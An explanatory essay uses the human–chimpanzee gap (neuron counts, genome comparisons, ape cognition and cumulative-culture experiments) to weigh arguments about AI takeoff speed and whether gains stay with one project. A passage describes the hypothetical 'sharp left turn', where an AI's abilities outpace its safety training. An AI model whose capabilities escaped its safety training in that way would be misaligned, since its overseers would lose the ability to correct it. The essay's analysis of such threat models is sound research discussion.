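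People had settled Australia and reached the Americas before anyone farmed, so they outstripped chimpanzees in range well before they did in numbers. When farming began about 12,000 years ago, more than 99% of the time since humans and chimpanzees split had passed, and there were probably still only a few million people. Today there are over 8 billion people and probably fewer than 300,000 wild chimpanzees.

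### A large primate brain

A human brain weighs between three and four times as much as a chimpanzee's. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts a brain's neurons by dissolving the tissue into an even liquid and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. By this method, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. About 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of our thinking, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the evidence doesn't justify such an exact total, which could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. But *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* gives humans about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans, so even 61 billion would be about twice as many as those apes have.

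Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain on a larger scale. Humans stand out among primates only in their total number of neurons. In rodents, neurons get bigger as brains do. A rodent with ten times as many neurons therefore needs a brain about 35 times as heavy, while a primate needs one only about 11 times as heavy. A human brain has roughly as many neurons as this primate rule predicts for its weight. She and her colleagues reported in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution as a consequence of concerted and mosaic changes* (2014) that the split of neurons between the cortex and the rest of the brain is also normal for a primate.

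Neuron counts also help explain why elephants, whose brains are larger than ours, haven't outdone humans. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human average. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, leaving about 6 billion in the rest of the brain. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* puts the cortex of whales and elephants at 6 to 11 billion neurons, against 12 to 16 billion in humans. However, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion cortical neurons, so their number can't be the whole explanation. Neanderthals, too, had brains about as large as those of the people who replaced them.

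The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and self-control, may have grown more than other parts of the human brain. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* cites old measurements in which it takes up nearly 30% of the cortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. In 2016, Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted neurons instead, and found that the region has about 8% of the cortex's neurons in both humans and other primates. The results differ partly because the region's boundaries were defined differently. Even if the region's share never changed, a human would still have far more prefrontal neurons than a chimpanzee.

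### What happened to "98% the same"

Only humans have certain genes that affect the growth of the cortex, and Yoo and colleagues confirmed several of these in their comparison. They began as copies of older genes. *NOTCH2NL* keeps the cells that produce neurons multiplying for longer. *SRGAP2C*, which appeared about 2.4 million years ago, slows the development of connections between neurons and allows more connections to form. In 2020, Michael Heide and colleagues put another of these genes, *ARHGAP11B*, into marmoset fetuses, and the fetuses developed a larger cortex with some folds. A few genetic changes can have large effects on a brain, though nobody has shown that a few are enough to turn a chimpanzee's brain into a human one.

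The claim that humans and chimpanzees share 98% or 99% of their DNA comes from lining up matching stretches of the two genomes and counting the single letters that differ. In the draft chimpanzee genome that geneticists published in 2005, about 1.2% of the letters in these stretches differed from the human ones. But the comparison left out DNA that had no clear match, and the draft was missing many of the most repetitive regions.

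Yoo and colleagues sequenced the genomes of six ape species almost completely, so they could compare those regions too. Depending on the species, between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape's genome either didn't line up with another's or didn't match it one to one. Suppose two editions of a book differ by one letter in a hundred in the chapters they share, but an eighth of the pages in each are in chapters that the other lacks or has in several copies. The editions are 99% the same if we count only the shared chapters, but less than 90% the same if we count every page.

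The new range covers comparisons among several apes, so it doesn't mean that humans and chimpanzees are up to 27.3% different. It also partly reflects how hard it is for software to line up repetitive DNA. Much of that DNA may do little, and at least 99% of human genes have a counterpart in the other apes. None of these percentages measures how well a brain works, so the Skeptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue would have been wrong to rely on any of them.

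### The same tests for apes and toddlers

If humans are simply cleverer than other apes, young children should do better than apes at every kind of problem. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The tasks took each participant three to five hours in all. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, such as keeping track of a reward as cups moved around. The social tasks involved communicating, copying a solution and working out what somebody was looking at or trying to do.

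| Average share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution somebody has shown | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, which later give them most of their other advantages. The copying task strongly influences this result because it makes up a third of the social score, despite having only three trials. Without it, the children would have scored about 68% on the social tasks and the chimpanzees about 48%, which halves the gap.

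The children had also been talking for about a year, and had spent much of that time with adults who pointed at things, named them and showed how they worked, so part of their social lead may have come from practice. The chimpanzees had grown up in sanctuaries, in close contact with human keepers but not in human families. The chimpanzees also had to read the gestures of another species, though Herrmann and colleagues say earlier studies found no significant difference when apes took the experimenter's place.

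The equal scores on physical tasks are hard to interpret because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains still had years of growth ahead. Adult humans would presumably have done far better, but the test can't show how much of that improvement comes from growing up and how much from being taught. The children already did better than the chimpanzees at some tasks about causes, such as working out which cup held a reward from the noise it made when shaken. Herrmann and colleagues accepted that humans might be specialised for understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

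The tasks may also be poor at detecting differences in intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, which have much smaller brains than apes, and found that their results were largely similar to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes similar abilities in ravens, whose brains weigh about 15 grams. If ravens can match chimpanzees on these tasks, a toddler who also matches them might still be better at harder problems that the tasks don't include.

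Later experiments have found more social understanding in chimpanzees than the 2007 scores suggest. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reviews studies in which chimpanzees looked towards the place where a person wrongly thought an object was, as if expecting the person to search there. Chimpanzees also directed warnings at group members who didn't yet know about a danger.

### The puzzle box

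Humans add to what they learn from others, so knowledge builds up over generations beyond what any one person could have invented. *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) tested why chimpanzees do so little of this, using a box with three stages. Sliding a door gave a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best one. Apes and monkeys got carrot, then apple, then grapes, and children got bigger and more attractive stickers at each stage.

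Dean and colleagues gave the box to groups of three- and four-year-old children for two and a half hours, and 15 of the 35 children solved the last stage. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had done so, and four others had reached the second stage. No capuchin monkey solved the last stage in 53 hours. The researchers also trained one female in each of four other chimpanzee groups to work the whole box, but this didn't help the rest much.

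The children worked on the box together. They told each other what to do 23 times, copied each other's actions, and gave away 215 of the stickers they had won. The chimpanzees and monkeys never taught each other or voluntarily gave food away. Every child who solved the last stage had benefited from teaching, copying or gifts, and Dean and colleagues concluded that these made the children's success possible.

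But the earlier experiment had tested children only in groups. In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) gave 35 other children twenty minutes each to work on the puzzle alone, and nine solved the last stage. Being in a group seems to have helped children mainly to get started. At least the first stage was solved by 27 children in the groups, but by only 16 working alone. In both experiments, 56% of these children went on to solve the last stage.

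The children who worked alone also did far better than the chimpanzees, so teaching and copying can't explain the whole difference between the species. Individual ability may explain some of it, and so may experience, since most children that age have played with buttons and dials, and an adult had told these children that there were three kinds of sticker to win. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the chimpanzee researcher Victoria Horner also questioned whether the children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for sweets instead of stickers.

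### What chimpanzees learn from each other

For years, some researchers argued that chimpanzees never copy skills from one another. On this view, each chimpanzee works out for itself how to fish for termites, and watching others only draws its attention to the right place or materials. A fair test of this claim must use a skill that chimpanzees don't discover by themselves.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, set one for 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in and let the drawer close. The machines stood in the enclosures for three months with about 75 balls around each, and nobody succeeded. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over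 the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill, all of them after being close by for at least nine successful attempts. The more successes a chimpanzee had seen, the faster it tended to learn.

Most of the chimpanzees never learned the skill. One, Renate, was nearby for 406 successes by others but never succeeded herself. Thieves took many of the recordings from the first three months, so the evidence of how hard the chimpanzees tried then is incomplete. Van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open whether the learners copied the actions or learned only which objects to use and where. Either way, chimpanzees can learn from others what they fail to discover alone. But people invented this skill and taught it to the first chimpanzee, and no chimpanzee had to improve on it.

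Chimpanzees are often slow to replace a method that works. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes experiments in which researchers taught chimpanzees a laborious way to open a box, then let them watch another chimpanzee use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched. Most switched once the researchers made the old method much worse, and many could then combine parts of both methods. Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) gave 167 children aged three to five a similar choice in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, and most changed to the better method after seeing it.

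Wild chimpanzees may nevertheless have built up some techniques in steps. Chimpanzees in the Congo region push a strong stick through hard soil to make a tunnel into a termite nest. They then pull a plant stem through their teeth to fray the tip, and lower it down the tunnel to fish out the termites. *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues, 2024) compared foraging techniques like these with genetic signs of past migration at 35 sites across Africa. Young females usually leave their birth group, so they can take skills as well as genes to neighbouring groups.

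Chimpanzees' most complex habits, which need a set of tools, had the strongest links to past migration, as one would expect if chimpanzees seldom invented them and mostly learned them from newcomers. According to University of Zurich's *“Genetic Time Machine” Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures*, migration had also linked places where chimpanzees use toolsets to places where they use only simpler versions, which suggests that some groups added to what others already did. Gunasekaram and colleagues think chimpanzee culture stayed simple because groups had too little contact, and that human ancestors began to accumulate more culture when they moved between groups more often.

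Nobody observed any of this happening, and because sticks rot, there is no record of which technique came first. A migrating female could also have passed on an inherited tendency along with a learned habit. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* acknowledges the same weakness in earlier claims about wild chimpanzees, where researchers infer a history of improvement without having observed one.

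Most researchers now accept that chimpanzees learn skills from each other and that human culture has accumulated vastly more. Whether chimpanzees have any cumulative culture depends partly on how the term is defined. Reindl and colleagues explain that some researchers require only that a skill improves as animals pass it on, which chimpanzees may satisfy. Others also require that no individual could have invented the result alone, and there is much less evidence of this outside humans.

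### How knowledge could enlarge brains

Henrich, whose model of Tasmanian tools attributed lost skills to a small population, also thinks that knowledge made human brains grow. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli, Henrich and colleagues, 2018) models this idea mathematically. In the model, when a group knows many useful things, individuals who are good at learning and remembering get more food and leave more children. Over many generations, brains become larger and better at learning, so the group can hold more knowledge, which makes a good brain even more useful. Childhood also gets longer, which allows more time to learn.

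This loop may not have started in every clever species because large brains need a lot of energy. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. An ape born with a larger brain has to feed it from the start, and if no one around it knows anything worth learning, the extra brain may use more energy than it helps the ape obtain. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that the loop runs away only under narrow conditions. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, a separate computer simulation, reached a similar conclusion. In its model, the animals already had to be fairly good at learning, both alone and from others, and occasionally had to invent a difficult but useful skill.

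Cooking is a possible example. Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated in 2012 that a human ancestor living on raw food would have had to eat for more than nine hours a day to support a body and brain the size of ours. Cooked food gives more energy for less chewing, and people have to learn to make a fire and keep it going. But the oldest widely accepted evidence of controlled fire is about a million years old, and brains had begun to grow well before that. Cutting and pounding food with stone tools might have helped earlier.

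Evidence from living apes also gives some support to the idea that evolving to learn from others makes animals better at solving problems alone. Wild Sumatran orangutans are more sociable than wild Bornean ones, so they have more chances to learn from each other. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) gave problems to both species in zoos, where their surroundings were similar, and the Sumatrans did better. However, two species can differ for many other reasons.

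The models show that such a loop is possible, but not that it happened. Hand axes fit this idea poorly, because brains grew a great deal during the million years in which the axes barely changed. But knowledge about plants, hunting or fire might have grown in that time and left little trace. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner* compares Henrich's theory with another, that people needed larger brains to outwit each other. As rivals got cleverer, each generation would have needed more intelligence to compete, even if tools didn't improve.

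### Brains or knowledge?

Human intelligence can be of little use without the right knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. They ate large quantities of nardoo, a fern that local people knew how to prepare safely, but grew weaker and died. They probably hadn't prepared it properly, and raw nardoo destroys vitamin B1.

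Growing up among people doesn't give a chimpanzee a human's command of language. From 1966, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a young chimpanzee called Washoe in Nevada and talked to her only in sign language. She learned more than a hundred signs, but researchers still dispute whether she combined them grammatically. A deaf child raised the same way would have used sentences within a few years.

Brains and knowledge multiply each other's effect, so neither can be given a fixed share of the credit. Suppose, for illustration, that what a species can do is proportional to its brainpower times its knowledge, and that both start at 1. If only brainpower rises, to 3, the total goes up by 2. If only knowledge rises, to 100, the total goes up by 99. If both rise, it goes up by 299, which is 198 more than the two separate gains combined. If Henrich is right, dividing the credit is even harder, because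 knowledge also caused part of the growth in brains.

People 300,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but no farms, writing or metal tools, and most of what people have gained since then has come from accumulated knowledge. Brains may have changed in ways that skulls don't show, but the gains of the last few centuries came too quickly for evolution to explain them. But a newborn human and a newborn chimpanzee both know almost nothing, and only the human can grow up to learn physics.

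## What the chimpanzee comparison shows about AI

People draw three separate claims about AI from the fact that humans outstripped chimpanzees. The first is that a modest change to a mind can make it vastly more powerful, and the second is that the extra power comes suddenly. The third, which matters most to Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement, is that those who have the change keep its benefits and everybody else falls behind.

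Any of these claims could be true without the others. A small improvement to AI might produce large gains but take decades to do so, or it might reach every developer within a week. Writers on the subject still often combine the claims. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) describes the dispute as between a breakthrough within a small group and a continuous, more widely distributed acceleration. That leaves out a sudden gain that many groups share and a gradual one that stays with a single group.

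### How much a small change can do

The human case gives the claim about size some support. A human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's but has the same main parts. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, points out that humans have no special engineering module that would explain why they reached the moon and chimpanzees didn't.

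In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky added an argument based on how much energy brain tissue uses. If better wiring had only let our ancestors do the same thinking with fewer neurons, their brains should have shrunk to save energy. Instead they grew about fourfold. Similarly, when lighting gets cheaper, people may light so many more rooms that they spend more on it overall. So better design seems to have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, and the benefit of extra thinking can't have fallen off sharply while brains were growing.

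But a bigger brain doesn't usually bring anything like this much power. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online post, objects that the human-chimpanzee comparison is a sample of one. A chimpanzee's brain is about twice as large as a baboon's, yet baboons live across much more of Africa and are almost certainly more numerous.

AI models have also grown far more than brains did in human evolution. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers learned in training. It cites an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, released four years later. That is about 1,200 times as many, or slightly more than quadrupling a brain's size five times. The later models could do much more than the earlier ones, but none left its rivals as far behind as humans left chimpanzees. Parameters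 aren't equivalent to neurons, and there could still be a threshold further on. The supplement allows that reaching one might take another three- or fourfold increase in size, or an entirely different design and a decade of research.

### Whether the same gain could happen again

Even if the change in human brains was small, the benefit may have come from crossing a threshold that can be crossed only once. Yudkowsky argued both sides of this objection at length.

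Yudkowsky began with the moon landing, which exaggerates the difference between one human brain and one chimpanzee brain. Some of the achievement is due to humans being far more numerous and able to share what they know, including through writing. One reply is that writing is useful only to a brain that can use it. Yudkowsky imagined engineers linking chimpanzees' brains so that skills passed directly from one to another. He thought the chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years.

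A sceptic can accept this and still think language made a one-time difference. Speech and then writing let people build on each other's thinking across whole populations and over centuries. If the ability to accumulate knowledge at all is what matters, humans already have it, so an AI with a better brain can't repeat that gain.

Yudkowsky answered that humans may have only just crossed the threshold, and might be only 1% of the way past it. They pass on knowledge slowly, through years of schooling, and lose much of it. An AI could copy a complete skill to another AI, and a project could run thousands of copies of its best researcher, all sharing their thoughts.

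But going from retaining nothing to retaining 1% might matter more than going from 1% to everything. Suppose each individual does one unit of thinking, and a population's achievement equals the total thinking it accumulates. A thousand individuals who retain 1% accumulate ten units, which is more than a hundred million who retain nothing. Yet even perfect sharing would not make up for the thousand's small numbers, since they would accumulate only a thousand units, while a hundred million who retained 1% would accumulate a million.

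That result depends on there being only a thousand AI copies. Ten million copies that retained everything would accumulate ten million units, ten times as many as the hundred million humans. How many copies a project can run depends on its computers, and the chimpanzee comparison provides no evidence about that.

Yudkowsky also asked why such large gains followed printing if speech had already provided most of the benefit. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Europe's growth didn't speed up until three centuries later.

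Another possible one-time gain is in the range of things a mind can understand. People can think about the number thirty-seven, which Yudkowsky believed chimpanzees couldn't represent. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind that reaches the human level can understand everything, so nothing more intelligent ever appears, however fast computers get. The idea resembles the computer science principle that any general-purpose computer can do whatever another can, given enough time and memory.

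Yudkowsky found this argument much less convincing than the one about language. An immortal person with endless paper could simulate the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann by following simple rules, and still not understand any of his mathematics. Some people never manage to learn linear algebra, so human minds don't grasp everything with ease. He admitted that every future technology anyone had thought of seemed to be within human understanding, but this isn't surprising, because people can list only the technologies they can imagine.

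In the end he was quite willing to believe that our ancestors had crossed thresholds, but extremely sceptical that no big ones were left, since people still can't expand or redesign their own brains. He also conceded that growth records alone could hardly confirm or refute the idea of a one-time gain.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), that the gain in ability from chimpanzees to humans can't recur. He calls the gap a "zero-to-one difference" because chimpanzees have no symbolic language and no technology that builds on earlier technology, while humans have both. Humans can already predict where the planets will be, and can only make those predictions slightly more accurate. Nobody can discover evolution by natural selection a second time. Larger libraries and more energy would also only add to what humans already have.

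Vinding also doubts that there is as much room above human ability as the comparison suggests. His example is chess, where ratings reflect how often one player beats another. A novice rates about 800, the highest rating any person has reached is 2,882, and he cites estimates that perfect play would rate around 3,600. The best human is therefore much closer to perfection than to a novice. Computers needed more than four decades and a millionfold increase in computing power to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion. But the gap between the best human and perfect play is still about 700 points, and a player that far behind scores less than 2% against the stronger one. Chess is also a small, closed game, and nobody knows of a similar ceiling on designing drugs or computer chips.

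His argument rules out repeating the same gain, but it leaves open a different gain of similar size. A mind that can copy itself in minutes would also have gone from zero to one, since no human can do it at all. Chimpanzees also may not have been at zero. They learn skills from each other and may have built up a few techniques in steps. If so, part of the human advantage came from having much more of an ability that chimpanzees have a little of, and AIs could have much more of it than humans do.

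### How suddenly the gain came

In an exchange with Christiano in September 2021, Yudkowsky called ten thousand years an eyeblink in evolutionary time and thought the equivalent in AI development might be a month or even an hour (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). The equivalent depends on which period one measures against, and the chimpanzee comparison gives no reason to prefer one period to another. People have farmed for about 12,000 years, which is 0.2% of the time since humans and chimpanzees split. The same share of the seventy years since AI research began is about seven weeks. Measured against the roughly four billion years since life began, the equivalent is under two hours, and measured against the 300,000 years in which people have had brains of about the present size, it is nearly three years.

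The step to human minds might also have been very unlikely. We couldn't tell from the fact that it happened on Earth, because only planets where it happened have anyone on them to think about it. Yudkowsky replied using work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Suppose many people each have five hours to pick five locks in a row. Some of the locks take ten hours on average and others take a hundred, so almost everyone fails. The few who succeed will have spent about the same time on each lock, on average, however hard it was. By the same reasoning, the very improbable steps in our evolution should be spread roughly evenly over Earth's history, hundreds of millions of years apart. Our ancestors split from chimpanzees far more recently than that, so Yudkowsky concluded that the step to human minds was probably about as easy for evolution as it looks.

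He expected it to be easy for engineers too. He would be astonished if they took eighty years to build something as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, an early human, and then another ninety to reach a modern human. But AI hasn't followed that route. Language models could write fluent essays when no robot could handle unfamiliar objects as well as a chimpanzee, so there was never a chimpanzee stage from which to measure the remaining distance.

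#### Christiano's explanation

Christiano thinks human abilities improved suddenly because evolution had not been selecting for them. A chimpanzee that was slightly better at science or at passing on knowledge would hardly have had more offspring. Such abilities are very valuable to a large group over many generations, but evolution doesn't select for traits because of their future benefits. Once conditions changed and these abilities began to help individuals, they could improve quickly.

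AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily. Products often improve gradually in the features that companies compete on. Phone cameras, for example, get a little better every year, while a feature that phone makers don't compete on, such as the headphone socket, can disappear from one model to the next. Christiano thinks chimpanzees are nearly useless at human work because nothing selected them for it, and that an AI at a comparable stage would already be worth using.

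Steady progress could still be very fast. In 2021 Christiano described AI doubling the speed of AI research, perhaps doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. If that pattern continued, every doubling after the first would happen within a single year. He would also expect a sudden jump if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or weren't able to, and then one day started, because the accumulated improvement could arrive all at once.

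#### Ngo's doubts

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined two assumptions behind Christiano's argument. The first is that some simple change would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, if evolution had favoured it. The second is that developers will keep pursuing every simple, powerful improvement to their AIs. Ngo was about 50% confident in the first and 30% confident in the second. If the two are independent, the chance that both hold is about 15%. But he described his estimates as very rough, and making them moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

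Ngo considered the possibility that culture is of little use to a species until it is already good at other things. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the first failure comes on average with the tenth learner. At 95% it comes with the twentieth, and at 99% with the hundredth. A small improvement in copying could therefore make knowledge last much longer. If so, someone deliberately breeding chimpanzees for culture would have seen the same sudden rise that evolution produced. Ngo put a 40% chance on this being the main reason other animals lack advanced culture, and 45% on Christiano's explanation that evolution didn't directly select for it. He gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for animals without other human abilities.

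The copying argument calls for some caution because skills differ in difficulty. A species that slowly got better at learning might master easy skills long before hard ones, so its stock of knowledge could grow gradually even if each skill became established suddenly.

Developers can miss things too. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks, most of the field dismissed neural networks for years. Such delays could matter more now because computing power keeps growing. If a good idea multiplies the value of hardware, finding it ten years late means applying it to far more hardware, which makes the jump bigger. Developers also train AIs on whatever they can measure, so they may fail to select for an important ability that they can't test for. If Christiano is right, evolution failed to select for culture in much the same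 way.

#### Yudkowsky's reply and the evidence since

Yudkowsky complained that Christiano was arguing from ignorance. AI developers select for different things than evolution did, but this doesn't show that their progress will be smooth. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it made humans by adding a fairly small number of genes to something like a chimpanzee. So there are designs in which a small addition brings abilities across many fields at once, and developers might come across one.

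He also repeated his point that a nearly identical design can have far less effect, and asked where the earlier company was with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. The business example is poor, because buyers and sellers go where the others already are, so a company can win a market without being much better than its rivals. He partly conceded the main point, accepting that selecting for general ability should change how it develops, and that AI might plausibly become general while still weaker than a human.

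The two men also disagreed about Codex, a model for writing computer code that OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly, at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought it was still nearly useless and expected coding assistants to improve gradually until they sped up programming a great deal. He was right about coding assistants, which improved step by step over several years until, by 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Even the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book mentions that the length of the tasks AIs can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, has grown roughly exponentially.

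Language models have also got further than Yudkowsky expected. In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), he suspected that their way of learning would stop improving them before they were as good at science as the least capable people. They have since produced original mathematical proofs. This supports Christiano's view of progress so far, and it weakens the case that useful abilities must arrive together. Smooth progress can still lead to a threshold, though, for example when the returns on reinvestment, *k*, rise from just below one to just above it.

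#### Pope and the genetic bottleneck

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, argued in 2023 that the human jump had a cause that is missing from AI training. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Only its genes reliably reach the next generation, and they change very slowly. Pope conservatively assumed that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, which adds up to about 1.2 billion adjustments over twenty years, while evolution takes one step. Even if culture passed on only one ten-thousandth of this learning, it would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

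On this account, humans advanced rapidly once culture let them keep some of the learning that other animals were losing. AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they put most of their computing power into training a few large models rather than training millions of small ones and deleting each in turn. They usually train a new model from scratch, but it uses so much more computing power than the last one that reusing the old work would save relatively little. Pope still thought that progress could become very fast if AIs did AI research or improved their own training data, but he didn't think human evolution was evidence for this.

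Other animals also pass on some of what they learn, so escaping the genetic bottleneck can't fully explain the human jump in ability. Pope answered that further conditions don't change his conclusion, because if the jump required both wasted learning and something else, a process without wasted learning won't repeat it.

AI may waste more of what it learns. An AI agent may spend hours working out how to do an unfamiliar job and then lose most of what it learned when the session ends, while thousands of other copies have to solve the same problem. Developers recover some of this knowledge by training later models on records of such work. If they found a way to keep nearly all of it, the gain might be large and quick. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests that poor long-term memory and an inability to keep learning may be holding AIs back, and that something might "click" once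 developers fix this.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discusses the same comparison in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its safety training fails to keep up. Byrnes first presents the argument from human evolution for expecting this, then argues that evolution isn't a great analogy for advanced AI. He also considers whether AIs can learn on their own, as people do, by judging whether new ideas make sense together. Researchers can study that question without settling what happened to our ancestors.

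### Whether the gain stays with one project

Yudkowsky's argument depends on human genes not having reached chimpanzees, so the case shows something conditional, which would be true even if chimpanzees had never existed. If a leader keeps improving, its improvements can't reach a laggard, and the laggard doesn't find equivalents of its own, the laggard will never catch up.

It is easy to overlook the condition about whether rivals can find equivalent improvements themselves. Chimpanzees had the same six million years as humans and didn't evolve similar minds. But several groups of people took up farming independently, and AI projects are more like those groups than like chimpanzees. The projects work on the same problems with similar tools, so a rival may find an improvement without copying it.

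Chimpanzees could not inherit human genes, and they learned very little from watching people because they lacked the ability rather than the contact. Researchers at a rival AI company can usually understand the leader's discovery if they hear about it, so the company is more like a country that is catching up than like the chimpanzees. That could change if AIs did the research and the leader's AI made discoveries that neither its rivals' staff nor their AIs could understand.

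It is also unclear which part of the human story corresponds to an AI project. Humans outstripped chimpanzees by passing useful knowledge between many groups, not through a single person or band, so the gain was local to the species but widely shared within it. Vinding emphasises this exchange between brains, and thinks that people who overlook it overestimate the chance that one AI will suddenly pull ahead. If a project is like a single clever person, then by analogy it would probably achieve little without others.

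But one project could contain a whole population of AIs. If it ran a million copies of an AI that shared all their information with each other and none with outsiders, the project would have its own culture. The comparison would then suggest that gains would be local, with the project in the position of humans and its rivals in the position of chimpanzees.

Ngo suggested in 2021 that humans would have developed more gradually if there had been another intelligent species from which they could learn culture. AIs can learn culture from what humans have written, and people can do the parts of a job that an AI can't. Yudkowsky answered that AI would probably have strange thresholds of its own, even if it didn't repeat the human one. Ngo's point about speed also applies to how widely gains spread. Most human knowledge is available to every project, so the first to make good use of it can't keep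 the others from learning it too.

The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests, without much argument, that a sudden gain in AI intelligence might also be local. When a laboratory finds the last missing piece, it says, that laboratory's AI might "separate from the pack", as humanity separated from other animals. A missing piece could produce a jump, but the AI would stay ahead only if other laboratories couldn't find or copy the piece in time. The supplement's own example of an important new design is the transformer, which soon spread far beyond Google.

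Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison altogether. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes them as objecting that both utopian and dystopian visions of AI tend to treat it as "akin to a separate species". Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute stresses continuity with the past and the role of institutions in directing AI's development. They are right that companies aren't species. But secrecy or incompatible design might still isolate two companies' AIs from each other, and finding out whether it does requires evidence about the AI industry.

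Yudkowsky's own conditions for a very local takeoff are also of this kind. He asked whether there were few leading projects, whether they published their research, whether only one project had the decisive improvement, and whether the AI could run on much more hardware and still act as a single system. The table shows how the comparison bears on each of the three claims.

| Claim | What the comparison establishes | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
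|---|---|---|---|
| A modest change to a mind can bring a vast change in power | This happened at least once, in a species that could also build up knowledge over generations | There may be other thresholds, since humans can't copy themselves or redesign their brains | Whether AI has such a threshold ahead of it, and how close it is |
| The change comes suddenly | Human power grew very quickly by the standards of evolution | An ability can improve fast once something begins to select for it | How long a jump in AI would take, and whether developers' constant search for usefulness would prevent one |
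| The gain stays with those who have it | A laggard that can neither receive improvements nor find its own can't catch up while the leader keeps improving | Contact isn't enough if the laggard can't learn from what it sees | Whether AI projects are more like separate species or trading countries |

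## What passes between AI projects today

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky listed the conditions he would expect in an extremely local takeoff and in an extremely global one. He warned that some conditions might suggest a local takeoff while others suggested a global one, as happened in 2025 and 2026. The table covers the conditions that people can already check. It leaves out those that nobody can test yet, such as whether a very large AI would break up into parts with goals of their own.

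| Question | Local takeoff | Worldwide takeoff | Evidence from 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How similar are AI designs? | Too varied for projects to share improvements | Similar enough to share them freely | Closer to worldwide |
| Do the leading projects publish their research? | Very little of it | Most improvements come from published work or trade | Closer to local, though followers publish a lot |
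| How many leading projects are there? | Few | Very many | Closer to local |
| How far ahead is the leader? | Slightly at first, then enormously after a late jump | Slightly throughout | Fits both so far |
| Can AIs trade what they have learned? | Relearning it from data is easier | Yes, freely | They mostly relearn it, but this is cheap |
| Do projects sell their innovations? | No, they keep them | Yes, to everyone | Companies sell the use of a model but keep the method |

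Most leading language models share the transformer design, so any company can try a published improvement to part of it, and the improvement may also help systems that recognise speech or images. But some shared improvements help the richest projects most. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that measures AI progress, points out that the transformer itself improves efficiency more for projects that train with more computing power.

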